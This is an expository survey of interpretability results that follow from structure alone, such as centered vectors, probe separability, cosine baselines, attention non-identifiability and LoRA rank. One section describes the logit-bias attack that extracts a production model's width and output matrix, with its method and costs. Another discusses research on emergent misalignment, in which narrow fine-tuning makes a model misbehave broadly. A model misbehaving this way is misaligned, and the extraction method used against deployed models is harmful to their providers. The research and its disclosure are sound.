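# Interpretability findings guaranteed in advance by the structure of the analyzed object

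## What it means for a finding to be guaranteed in advance

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. A network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, and each layer does arithmetic with weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For every input, or for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, a layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation. In a large language model this vector has thousands of entries, and researchers treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many published claims about what a model "represents" are about how these points are arranged, for example that they lie within a few dimensions or have the same arrangement as the points of another network. Some of these results would have been the same if the network had learned something else or nothing at all.

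Take a researcher who wants to know how a model represents the four seasons. She averages the activations over many texts about each season, which gives her four vectors of 4,096 numbers. She subtracts the mean of the four, to take out whatever all the season texts share, and finds that the remaining vectors fit into three dimensions out of 4,096. It sounds like a compact code for seasons, but arithmetic alone produces it. For k vectors v₁, …, vₖ with mean m, write dᵢ = vᵢ − m. Then

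d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ = 0, so dₖ = −(d₁ + … + dₖ₋₁).

Once their mean is subtracted, k vectors span at most k − 1 dimensions, because the last is a combination of the others. For example, 3 and 7 have mean 5, and subtracting it leaves −2 and 2, each the negative of the other. Four long lists of dice rolls, once centered, would fit into three dimensions just as the vectors for the four seasons do.

Some methods openly assume this limit. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) splits a language model's representation space into a part that carries a concept and a part that does not, and gives the concept part one dimension fewer than the concept has values. The number is an assumption here, and it becomes a problem only when it is reported as a result.

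*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one finding that was partly guaranteed in advance and another that was not. Xing and colleagues computed vectors for six emotions in three models that read both text and images, using seven sources of stories and pictures. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most and ranks them. PCA first subtracts the mean, so six vectors leave five components, whatever the model. The first two components held 55 to 75% of the variance. At least 40% was guaranteed, because the top two of five ranked shares can never hold less, and the paper itself gives 40% as the figure for an even spread. Only the 15 to 35 points above that could be evidence that the emotions lie close to a plane.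 The better evidence is that positions along the first component tracked human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with a median correlation of 0.90 across the 21 combinations of model and source. The number of vectors does not guarantee this correlation, although each of the 21 values rests on only six points.

The k − 1 limit stops mattering when there are many more vectors. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied PCA to between 377 and 463 centered vectors, depending on the model, each for a role that a language model can play. If the variance had been spread evenly, covering 70% of it would have taken more than 260 components, but it took only 4 to 19. The k − 1 rule cannot explain a gap that large, but that doesn't establish that training does. A base model not yet trained to act as an assistant gave nearly identical components when it processed the assistant model's responses. *The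 Assistant Axis* takes this as a sign that the axes come from the original training text, but the responses themselves could also carry the structure into any network.

### The definition and its three grades

A finding is guaranteed in advance if the same analysis would return it, exactly or almost surely, for any network with the same architecture and training setup, whatever the network had learned. To test for this, one asks whether the result could have been different if the network had learned something else while the architecture, training recipe, number of samples and analysis code stayed the same.

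Some guarantees are exact, such as the k − 1 limit, which follows from algebra. A result below an exact limit can still be a discovery. If six centered emotion vectors had spanned only two dimensions instead of the five allowed, the difference would have needed an explanation.

Other findings are guaranteed only with overwhelming probability. A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some property from activations. A linear probe trained on 1,000 sentences, with 4,096 activation entries for each, can almost surely fit any labels, even ones assigned by coin flip. It fails only in special cases, such as when two sentences with different labels have identical activations. Perfect accuracy on the training sentences is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the property. High accuracy on new sentences is not guaranteed in this way.

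The weakest grade, and the easiest to overlook, is a raised baseline, where a score is above zero by chance or by construction and only the excess counts. The 40% in the emotion example is such a baseline. Often researchers can't work out the baseline on paper and have to measure it by running the analysis on data without the claimed structure. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about networks trained on biological data with such controls, and at least 15 large effects vanished. One geometric measure had improved predictions in all 24 comparisons, but the improvement did not survive the controls in any of the six data splits.

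### Where the guarantees come from

The most common source of guaranteed findings is a small sample in a large space, as with the seasons and the emotions. A few points in a space with thousands of dimensions will always look low-dimensional and will usually be easy to separate.

A model's architecture can also guarantee a finding in advance. Most language models are transformers, whose layers communicate by adding their outputs to a running sum without overwriting it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that this is why researchers speak of a "residual stream", a term it credits to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, read from this stream and write back to it through narrow matrices. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) notes that what each head writes has low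 rank relative to the width of the stream, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix. If the stream has 768 dimensions and a head has 64, the head can write in at most 64 directions. The matrix that reads 768 numbers and reduces them to 64 has a null space, the set of inputs it sends to zero, of at least 704 dimensions. Changing the input along those directions has no effect on the matrix's output. The model's configuration file sets these dimensions, so the finding that a head "uses only a small subspace" is guaranteed before anyone examines the head.

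The way a network is parameterized during training can also guarantee a finding. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing a weight matrix W and training two thin matrices B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If B has r columns and A has r rows, the change BA has rank at most r. If a researcher sets r to 8, every fine-tuned behavior must come from a weight change with at most eight directions.

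The objective of the analysis tool can also guarantee a finding. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used an SAE that keeps 32 entries active per activation. Such an SAE gives a sparse description of any network because the number of active entries is fixed in advance. Search procedures raise the same problem, though it is harder to see. Activation patching replaces all or part of an activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. Some methods search for a way of reading the activations under which patching produces the output a hypothesis predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proved that, under mild conditions and with no limit on how complicated the reading may be, such a search can match any algorithm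 to any network. In experiments, the search scored almost perfectly on networks with random weights.

### The dead salmon and its successors

Neuroscience has also produced findings of this sort. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what those people were feeling. The analysis divided the scanned volume into small cells, called voxels, and tested each one for a difference between photographs and rest. At a threshold of 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would be expected to pass by chance, and false positives tend to cluster because neighboring voxels vary together. When the group corrected for the number of tests, no voxel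 passed, even at a threshold as lax as 0.25.

In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of the relevant 2008 papers in *NeuroImage* had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Their study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how the field thinks about corrections.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collected cases in which standard methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and added a demonstration with probes on randomized copies of the language model BERT. They argue that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate inferred from records of the network's computation, so it needs a stated uncertainty and a comparison with rival explanations of that computation. They propose a formal test for this purpose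 and distinguish four ways an explanation can fail.

Estimation error is the difference between the explanation found with finite data and the one that unlimited data would have given. Misspecification means that the researcher allowed only explanations that cannot fit, such as straight-line features in a network that stores the information along curves. More data will not help, because even the best candidate has a high error.

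Non-identifiability is the opposite problem, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues give a small example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A common way to test a proposed circuit, meaning a subset of components that supposedly produces the behavior, is to switch everything else off and see whether the behavior survives. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 eliminates the B-only circuit, which predicts 0 when the real output is 1. Forcing B to 1 instead eliminates the A-only circuit. In larger networks, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between the candidate circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025),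 in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, had already asked whether a given behavior has a unique mechanistic explanation, and found many incompatible ones in toy models.

The remaining failure is a mismatch between the claim and the estimand, the quantity that the analysis actually estimates. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) gives an example. Probes at one layer of a language model distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with 100% accuracy, and a test with 5,000 random reshufflings of the labels gave p < 0.0002. But the tasks also differed in format, which explained the whole separation, so the probes had detected a real difference in format rather than in reasoning.

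Most guaranteed findings belong under this last heading. The season researcher measured the rank of her vectors correctly, but the rank has no bearing on what the model knows about seasons. Search tools that can fit any network are closer to non-identifiability, which Méloux and colleagues regard as the root of the field's problems. That diagnosis seems a stretch for exact guarantees, since there is a single correct answer and everyone could have known it beforehand. Méloux and colleagues also consider the objection that interpretability needs better methods more than it needs statistics. They reply that many of the fixes proposed so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. That reply is fair for raised baselines, but a line of algebra is enough for the k − 1 rule.

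### Why a correction is no cure

The salmon result was a simple estimation error. Its 16 voxels passed the threshold by chance, out of thousands tested, and a second scan would probably have turned up different ones. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows, so that noise rarely passes it.

The researcher ran one test and found that the seasons occupy three dimensions. She will find three or fewer every time she repeats it, whether with new texts, on another company's model, or on ten thousand networks. Because chance plays no part in this result, a stricter threshold cannot remove it. She needs to run the same procedure on something that lacks the learned structure and compare the results.

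*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives the simplest example, which comes from physics. A simplified description of a moving system should be able to predict its own future values, a property known as closure. A description that assigns zero to every state has this property automatically, because its next value is always zero. On a public collection of chaotic systems, this description passed the closure test in 124 of 129 cases. The other five failed on a numerical technicality, and a reformulated version passed in all 129. The test used fresh trajectories, so overfitting did not explain the result, and more observations would not have changed it. A different requirement, that the description preserve chosen measurable quantities of the original system, detected the problem every time.

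### Forced does not mean false

The season vectors do lie in three dimensions, and a LoRA update does have low rank, which is why it takes little space to store. The mistake is inferring from such facts what training put into the network. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) lists the general version as an open problem: how to distinguish patterns in the input data, the model's own processing, and patterns that exist mainly in researchers' minds.

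A high baseline also calls for care when a probe fails to beat it. When Méloux and colleagues trained probes to read parts of speech from BERT, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on randomized copies of the network. They warn against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, and remains readable after passing through random weights. An engineer can therefore still extract parts of speech from those layers, but only the margin over the random network supports a claim that a layer computes them.

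## Proofs: what rank and dimension force on any network

A short proof can establish some baselines without a random network. Such a proof uses the number of examples, the width of a layer (the length of its activation vectors) and the shapes of its matrices, all of which researchers know before training. The results are guaranteed only when the proof's assumptions hold, and real transformers break several of those assumptions.

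### Any labeling of a few points is separable

A two-class linear probe is trained to find a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a line in a plane, with one class on each side. If n points are in general position in d dimensions and n ≤ d + 1, such a hyperplane exists however the two labels are assigned. General position rules out coincidences such as three points on one line or four in one plane. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes that random points from a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction are in general position with probability one.

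A linear probe has d weights and an intercept, and each training example adds one linear equation that sets the probe's score equal to the label. If there are at most d + 1 examples and their points are in general position, a solution exists whatever the labels are. The labels can be any numbers, so a linear regression can fit 500 arbitrary dates exactly under the same conditions.

The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. Of the 2ⁿ possible labelings, a hyperplane can separate

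C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d) ].

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof for hyperplanes through the origin. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) adds the intercept by appending a constant 1 to every point, which gives the version above. The proof adds one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the old points according to their labels can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labeling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1). In a plane, the formula gives all 8 labelings of three points and 14 of the 16 labelings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labelings that fail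 give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

A probe on 4,096 dimensions can fit all 2⁵⁰⁰ labelings of 500 prompts. The fraction of labelings it can fit stays at one up to 4,097 prompts and is still almost one at 7,500. It is exactly one half at 8,194 and almost zero at 9,000.

Cover's recursion also explains why only accuracy on new examples counts. The term C(n, d−1) is the number of labelings that allow the new point to fall on either side, and when n ≤ d, every labeling does. In that case, for any perfect fit to 500 prompts, another perfect fit gives prompt 501 the opposite label. A probe's success on new prompts must therefore come from structure in the activations, together with the training method's preference for some perfect fits over others.

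Real probing experiments fall in this range. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports substantial overfitting in a probe with 2,625 training cases in 5,376 dimensions. On a control task, the score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 cases to 421 and 852. A perfect fit to the training cases was possible at all three sizes, so training accuracy could not have revealed the improvement. *RAPTOR* (2026), which introduces a method for training probes, checked separability directly on six datasets across 28 layers and found the training data separable in 152 of the 168 combinations. The optimizer did not always converge, so some of the other 16 may also be separable.

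Others may be real, because activations are not always in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theorem to data that lie on low-dimensional sets. Cover's capacity, the number of points beyond which most labelings become inseparable, is twice the dimension of the space. In the extended theorem, it is twice the smallest dimension that any component of the data spans. If activations lay exactly in a 100-dimensional subspace, a probe without an intercept could no longer fit most random labelings of 500 prompts. If they lay only approximately in that subspace, an unpenalized probe could fit more of these labelings by using tiny variations in the remaining directions.

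Measuring accuracy on held-out examples removes this guarantee but leaves other problems. The probes in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* detected format, yet they reached a perfect score under cross-validation, which scores each example with a probe that did not train on it. Having more dimensions than examples also inflates some scores that compare two networks.

### Orthogonal directions are the default

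Researchers often represent a concept as a direction in activation space, for example the difference between average activations on happy and sad texts. They compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). For two random directions in d dimensions, the cosine averages zero, with standard deviation 1/√d.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) explains why two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along one axis, the cosine between them is the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The second direction's squared length of 1 is spread over d coordinates, about 1/d each, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. At d = 4,096 this is 0.016, which puts the angle within about one degree of perpendicular.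 *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and finds that at d = 768, over 99.7% of random pairs have cosines between −0.108 and 0.108.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal, so orthogonality between two concepts' directions is weak evidence that a model keeps the concepts apart. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compared the directions of linear probes for different features with random vectors in about 8,000 dimensions, where 99.9% of cosines fall within 0.036 of zero, and concluded that the probe weights are effectively uncorrelated. That description may be right, but meaningless directions would have passed the same comparison.

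Alignment between directions is more informative than a lack of it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three cues had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. For random directions, any cosine above 0.05 is already more than three standard deviations from zero, so this alignment needs an explanation. The vector for a fourth cue was unaligned with the other three, as an arbitrary direction would be.

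The 1/√d rule assumes that all directions are equally likely, so it fails when a few dimensions dominate. Suppose 4,095 coordinates of an activation vary randomly with a typical size of 1, and the last equals 100 for every token. The squared length is then about 14,100, of which 10,000 comes from the shared coordinate, so any two tokens have a cosine of about 0.71. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measured each dimension's contribution to the cosine and found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominated it in transformer language models. Such dimensions persisted in later models, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) recounts work on "massive activations", single entries with magnitudes in the thousands. Average cosines in typical transformers are therefore far from what evenly spread random vectors would give, as *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in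 Transformers* (2024) found for several kinds of data.

Subtracting the mean activation removes a constant such as the 100 above, but it does not always restore the default. Let the last coordinate be +100 for half of the tokens and −100 for the other half. The mean is now zero and so is the average cosine, yet individual pairs have cosines near +0.71 or −0.71. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) makes the general point that the average cosine of zero-mean data is zero whatever the shape of the data. The spread of the cosines is more telling. For centered, roughly Gaussian data with variances λ₁, …, λ_d along its principal directions, the standard deviation is about 1/√d_eff, where

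d_eff = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

If all the variances are equal, d_eff is d. In the example with ±100, d_eff is about 2, and 1/√2 is again about 0.71. Whitening rescales activations until every direction has the same variance, so d_eff equals d by construction.

A slight departure from a right angle is not a strong sign of related meaning if the vectors share a few large coordinates. Levin (2026) treats it as one in *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science*, an essay on what generative AI means for education, because independence is the default in high-dimensional spaces. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts, and the median cosine between "warmth vs coldness" and the other 1,035 was 0.163. At a width of 4,096, this would be ten standard deviations from zero for random vectors, but warmth can hardly be closely related to half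 of all concepts. A component common to many of the vectors is a likelier explanation. A better baseline for any one pair is the typical pair in the same set, which *From Stories to Features* uses when it says that related concepts align more strongly.

Measurement noise has the opposite effect and makes related vectors look closer to orthogonal than they are. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compared vectors for the same concept from text and from images, and counted a cosine as above baseline if it exceeded 2/√d. It also computed each vector twice, once from each random half of the data. Most of these pairs had a cosine of at least 0.91, but for emotion and spatial image vectors in two of the three models the cosine was between 0.45 and 0.84. If two concepts had the same true direction and each had a split-half cosine of 0.45, their measured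 cosine on the full data would be only about 0.62.

Centering a small set of concept vectors also changes the default cosine between them. If k vectors of equal length sum to zero, the squared length of their sum is also zero, which forces the average cosine between pairs to be −1/(k−1). Three such vectors are about 120° apart, the angle that *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* uses as a baseline for triples. Four centered season vectors of equal length would have an average cosine of −1/3. This negative average results from subtracting the mean, so it isn't evidence that the model represents the seasons as opposites.

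### Chance overlap between subspaces

Claims about shared structure often concern whole subspaces, such as the directions that two tasks use. To measure the overlap between two r-dimensional subspaces, researchers often take r perpendicular unit vectors spanning each, square the cosine between every vector in the first set and every vector in the second, add the squares and divide by r. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. For two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space it averages r/d, because there are r² pairs and each squared cosine averages 1/d.

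With r = 8 and d = 4,096, the chance score is 0.002, so near-zero overlap between two small subspaces is no evidence that training separated them. With r = 2,048, the chance score is 0.5, so a score of 0.5 does not support the claim that two tasks share half of their structure. If the dimensions of the two subspaces add up to more than d, the subspaces must share at least one direction.

The baseline also depends on the summary statistic. Some analyses report only the best match, the largest cosine between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. For random subspaces with r much smaller than d but not tiny, this is close to 2√(r/d). At r = 64 and d = 4,096 it is about 0.25, which is 16 times 1/√d, the standard deviation for a single pair of random directions. Comparing the best match with 1/√d would therefore make even random subspaces look aligned every time.

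Unequal variance also raises the baseline here. Suppose two 8-dimensional subspaces come from PCA on activations whose variance lies almost entirely in the same 100 directions. Two random 8-dimensional subspaces within the span of those directions overlap by 8/100 on average, about 40 times the average overlap in the full space.

### What heads can write and what logits can span

An attention head of size 64 can use at most 64 directions, because a product of matrices has rank no larger than that of any factor. Training can affect which 64 directions the head uses, but in a stream of width 768, two heads with random directions would already overlap by 64/768, or 0.083. By the same rule, the output matrix of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, has a null space.

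At the end of a language model, a matrix W turns the last activation, of width h, into one score per vocabulary entry. These scores, the logits, determine the probabilities of the next token. The logits for n prompts form the columns of a matrix Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n final activations, so the rank of Q is at most h. The smallest LLaMA model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 entries. The logits of any model with these sizes lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions within the 32,000-dimensional logit space. This bound follows from the shape of W, so it is not evidence that the possible continuations of a text have a simple structure.

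*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) turns this bound into an attack that recovers a model's width, h, which companies selling access to models often keep secret. With more than h random prompts, the logit vectors become linearly dependent, and the number of independent ones gives h. The attack finds this number from the singular values of Q, the matrix of logit vectors, which measure its extent in successive directions. Rounding errors keep the extra singular values from being exactly zero, so the attack looks for the point where they drop sharply. On open models of known width, it returned 2,047 for a width of 2,048 and 8,192 for a width of 8,192.

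The commercial services returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, not full logit vectors, but let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues varied the bias over many queries to reconstruct the full vectors. For less than $20, they recovered the whole matrix W of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to a linear transformation, and confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $200, they recovered the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. After they disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive.

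The forced rank was informative because the architecture was unknown. It would have revealed just as much about a model with random weights. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, although the attack returned 757. Carlini and colleagues traced the difference to the model, whose final activations effectively occupy only 757 dimensions. The upper bound alone doesn't explain the 11 missing dimensions, so that part of the result could reflect training.

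### Attention weights that the output does not determine

For each token, an attention head computes a positive weight for every token it can attend to, and these weights sum to one. Its output is the weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. Many studies have used the weights to explain which words mattered. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that for long inputs, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output.

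An attention head's output is the product AT, where A holds the attention weights and T has one row per token. With n tokens and head size d_v, T has rank at most d_v. When n exceeds d_v, some rows of T are linear combinations of others, so the weights can change without changing the output. The changes that preserve the output form a space of at least n − d_v dimensions, or n − d_v − 1 if the weights must still sum to one. The weights must also stay positive, but small enough changes always keep them so because the original weights are all strictly positive. The base version of the language model BERT has heads of size 64 and accepts up to 512 tokens, as *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) sets out. At full length, each token's weights can therefore vary in at least 447 dimensions while still summing to one and giving the same output.

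Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of A that T maps to zero. In BERT on Wikipedia, it matched the raw weights exactly for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged increasingly as the texts grew longer. Earlier work had found that heads in the middle layers attend heavily to the marker that separates sentences. The peak at this marker disappeared in effective attention, so it had no effect on what those heads computed. One drawback is that effective weights can be negative, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different projection that keeps them a probability distribution.

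In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues point out that the argument overlooks a limit on the weights a head can produce. The head computes them from two narrow sets of vectors, the queries and keys, so the matrix of scores behind the weights has rank at most the key size, which is 64 in their model. For each of a set of movie reviews 66 to 128 tokens long, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights, all of which required a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce. This weakens the claim that the head could have attended differently, but it doesn't prove that the weights are unique, because randomly constructed alternatives will almost always have high rank even if low-rank ones exist. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider the weights unfit for interpretation.

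For a given model and input, we can read off the attention weights exactly, but the proof undercuts the inference from "the head put 30% of its weight on this word" to "this word supplied 30% of what the head passed on". That inference is safer for short inputs, although rows of T can be linearly dependent even when n is below the head size, for instance if two tokens have identical vectors.

### Pure attention drives token vectors together

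Attention is a weighted average, and repeated averaging makes things alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this happens in a network of attention layers alone. They removed the skip connections, which carry each layer's input forward so that the layer only adds to it, and the MLPs. Let ρ measure how far the token vectors are from being identical. For a single head, one layer gives

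ρ_new ≤ c ρ³,

where c depends on the size of the weights. If c = 1 and ρ starts at 0.1, two layers bring it to at most 0.000000001. The cube appears because similar tokens also produce similar attention patterns, so each round of averaging is more uniform than the last. In the limit all tokens share one vector, and the matrix of token vectors has rank one.

The guarantee holds only when the weights are small and the tokens start fairly close together, since with c = 1 and ρ = 2 the bound allows growth. In experiments, the collapse was more widespread than the theorem requires. Dong and colleagues switched off the skip connections in BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and measured ρ at each layer on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed quickly, before and after training. The theorem therefore weakens any claim that a trained attention stack has learned to merge its tokens when the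 stack is studied without its skip connections.

*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou et al., 2024) later proved that collapse still occurs when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in GPT models. It is enough that all tokens can attend to some common token, directly or through other tokens. The proof gives an ordinary exponential rate instead of the cubic one. The paper also refuted the earlier conclusion that layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector, plays no role. With normalization, some weight matrices still lead to collapse, while others let the tokens settle at any rank from one to full.

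Skip connections are the main reason working transformers avoid rank collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) proves that with a skip connection, an attention layer raises the rank of almost every input that lacks full rank. Exact rank is a weak measure of collapse, though, since a set of token vectors can have full rank while every pair has a cosine of 0.99. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports partial collapse in GPT-2 and vision transformers, where many tokens align almost perfectly while others do not. *Force without transmission* (2026) trained networks of about 10 million parameters and produced collapse by weakening the skip connection. With the connection intact, neither stronger weight decay nor larger initial weights caused collapse.

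In real transformers, the remaining consequence for interpretability is a higher baseline for similarity between token vectors. According to *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026), attention to earlier tokens increases this similarity at every layer of an untrained network. The effect is strong enough that designs that normalize after adding each layer's output begin training close to collapse. If the tokens of a sentence have nearly parallel vectors in a late layer, only the similarity beyond what was present at initialization can count as learned.

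## Experiments that change the adapter, the rank or the random seed

The proofs so far needed only the shapes of a network's matrices. Training choices, such as an adapter's rank or the random seed, can also produce findings that look like discoveries. Researchers can settle some of these cases with algebra. In the rest, they have to change the choice, retrain and see whether the finding changes too.

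### Why a rank-one adapter moves activations along one line

In LoRA, which replaces W with W + BA, people call the pair of thin matrices an adapter. At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (a·x)b.

Since a·x is one number, the adapter moves the output along b for every input, whatever the training data were. If b is (2, 1) and a·x is 3 for one token and −1 for another, the adapter adds (6, 3) and (−2, −1), which lie on the same line. Training determines only the line and how far the output moves along it for each input. The finding that "fine-tuning acts through one direction" is therefore guaranteed at that layer's output, but not in later layers, which are nonlinear and can turn shifts along one line into shifts in many directions.

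*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (ICML 2026) works out which parts of an attention head obey this rule. It studies linear attention, a simplified form that omits the step that turns attention scores into positive weights summing to one. A head's query and key matrices determine the score sᵢ of each token i, and its value and output matrices determine the vector vᵢ that the token contributes. The head adds the sum of all sᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. The paper proves that a rank-one update to the value or output matrix can shift the stream only along a single fixed direction, regardless of the data.

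The proof does not carry over to the query and key matrices. If we add baᵀ to the query matrix, the score of token i changes by (a·x)(b·kᵢ), where kᵢ is that token's key vector, and the head's output changes by

(a·x) × [ (b·k₁)v₁ + (b·k₂)v₂ + … ].

The sum in brackets depends on the tokens in the context, so the direction can differ between texts. In the paper's experiments, value and output updates gave exactly rank-one shifts. Query and key updates gave less concentrated shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behavior. When all the attention matrices were trainable, the query and key changes also mattered, and their effect did not simply add to that of the value and output changes.

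An update that always moves activations along b can still move them by different amounts, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount every time. Where one steers also matters. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) found that in a Llama model, the MLP accounts for only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of a block's output, so steering the MLP's output alone cannot reproduce every change from fine-tuning the whole block.

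### Studies that use low rank as an instrument

Some researchers choose rank one because it makes a fine-tune easier to study. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ed and Anna did this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. They showed that one rank-one adapter in Qwen2.5-14B is enough to cause it. The adapter modifies a matrix that writes into the residual stream, so its vector b has to act like a steering vector whose strength varies by token. But nothing guaranteed that such a small change would produce broad misbehavior.

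Ed and Anna also extracted a direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned responses from the average on misaligned ones. The difference between two averages is always a single vector, so this method returns one direction per layer for any model. But the direction might not have transferred to other fine-tunes. They took one such vector from a model with nine rank-one adapters, trained on bad medical advice, and removed that direction from the activations of a model with 336 adapters, trained on extreme-sports advice. The second model's rate of misaligned responses fell from 20.2% to 4.5%.

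At the same layer, b and the difference vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04, although adding either one to the activations makes the model misaligned. Removing the difference direction from b reduced misalignment by 30%, while removing it from the whole residual stream at that layer reduced it by 76%. The changes the two vectors caused in later activations were more similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.42. Ed and Anna suggest that the vectors share a relevant component amid a lot of noise, or that later layers respond similarly to different directions. Under either explanation, the adapter's single direction at one layer does not establish that the model has a single direction for misalignment.

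Rank one also means that each adapter produces one number per token, a·x, which researchers can read directly. In the nine-adapter model, two of these numbers mainly tracked medical misalignment and six tracked misalignment in general. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported this split, which the low rank did not guarantee.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, also state explicitly that they enforce a minimal difference between two models in order to study it. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, with a rank-one adapter on each of seven matrices in every layer. That makes 448 adapter directions, so "rank one" does not mean that a single direction carries reasoning. The adapters recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave on three benchmarks,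 and they might well have recovered less. The 73% comes from the mathematics contest AIME, where the scores correspond to 7 of 30 problems solved by the original model, 15 by the adapted model and 18 by the fully fine-tuned one.

Ward and colleagues compared the adapter readings with ordinary MLP neurons of the original model and found them about equally likely to track one clear concept, so this clarity is not specific to the adapters. The adapter readings differed in content, responding more often to things like mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning. Attempts to steer the model with the adapter directions were inconclusive, and had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation size.

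In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that no single training example states. For example, a model trained on distances between "City 12345" and other cities can name the real city. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that fine-tuning often produces this ability by adding essentially one steering vector. A rank-one adapter can only add multiples of one vector, but their adapters on Gemma 3 12B had rank 64. They recorded what an adapter at a single layer added at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. Random directions in 64 dimensions would typically have cosines of about ±0.125, so the rank limit does not explain the result.

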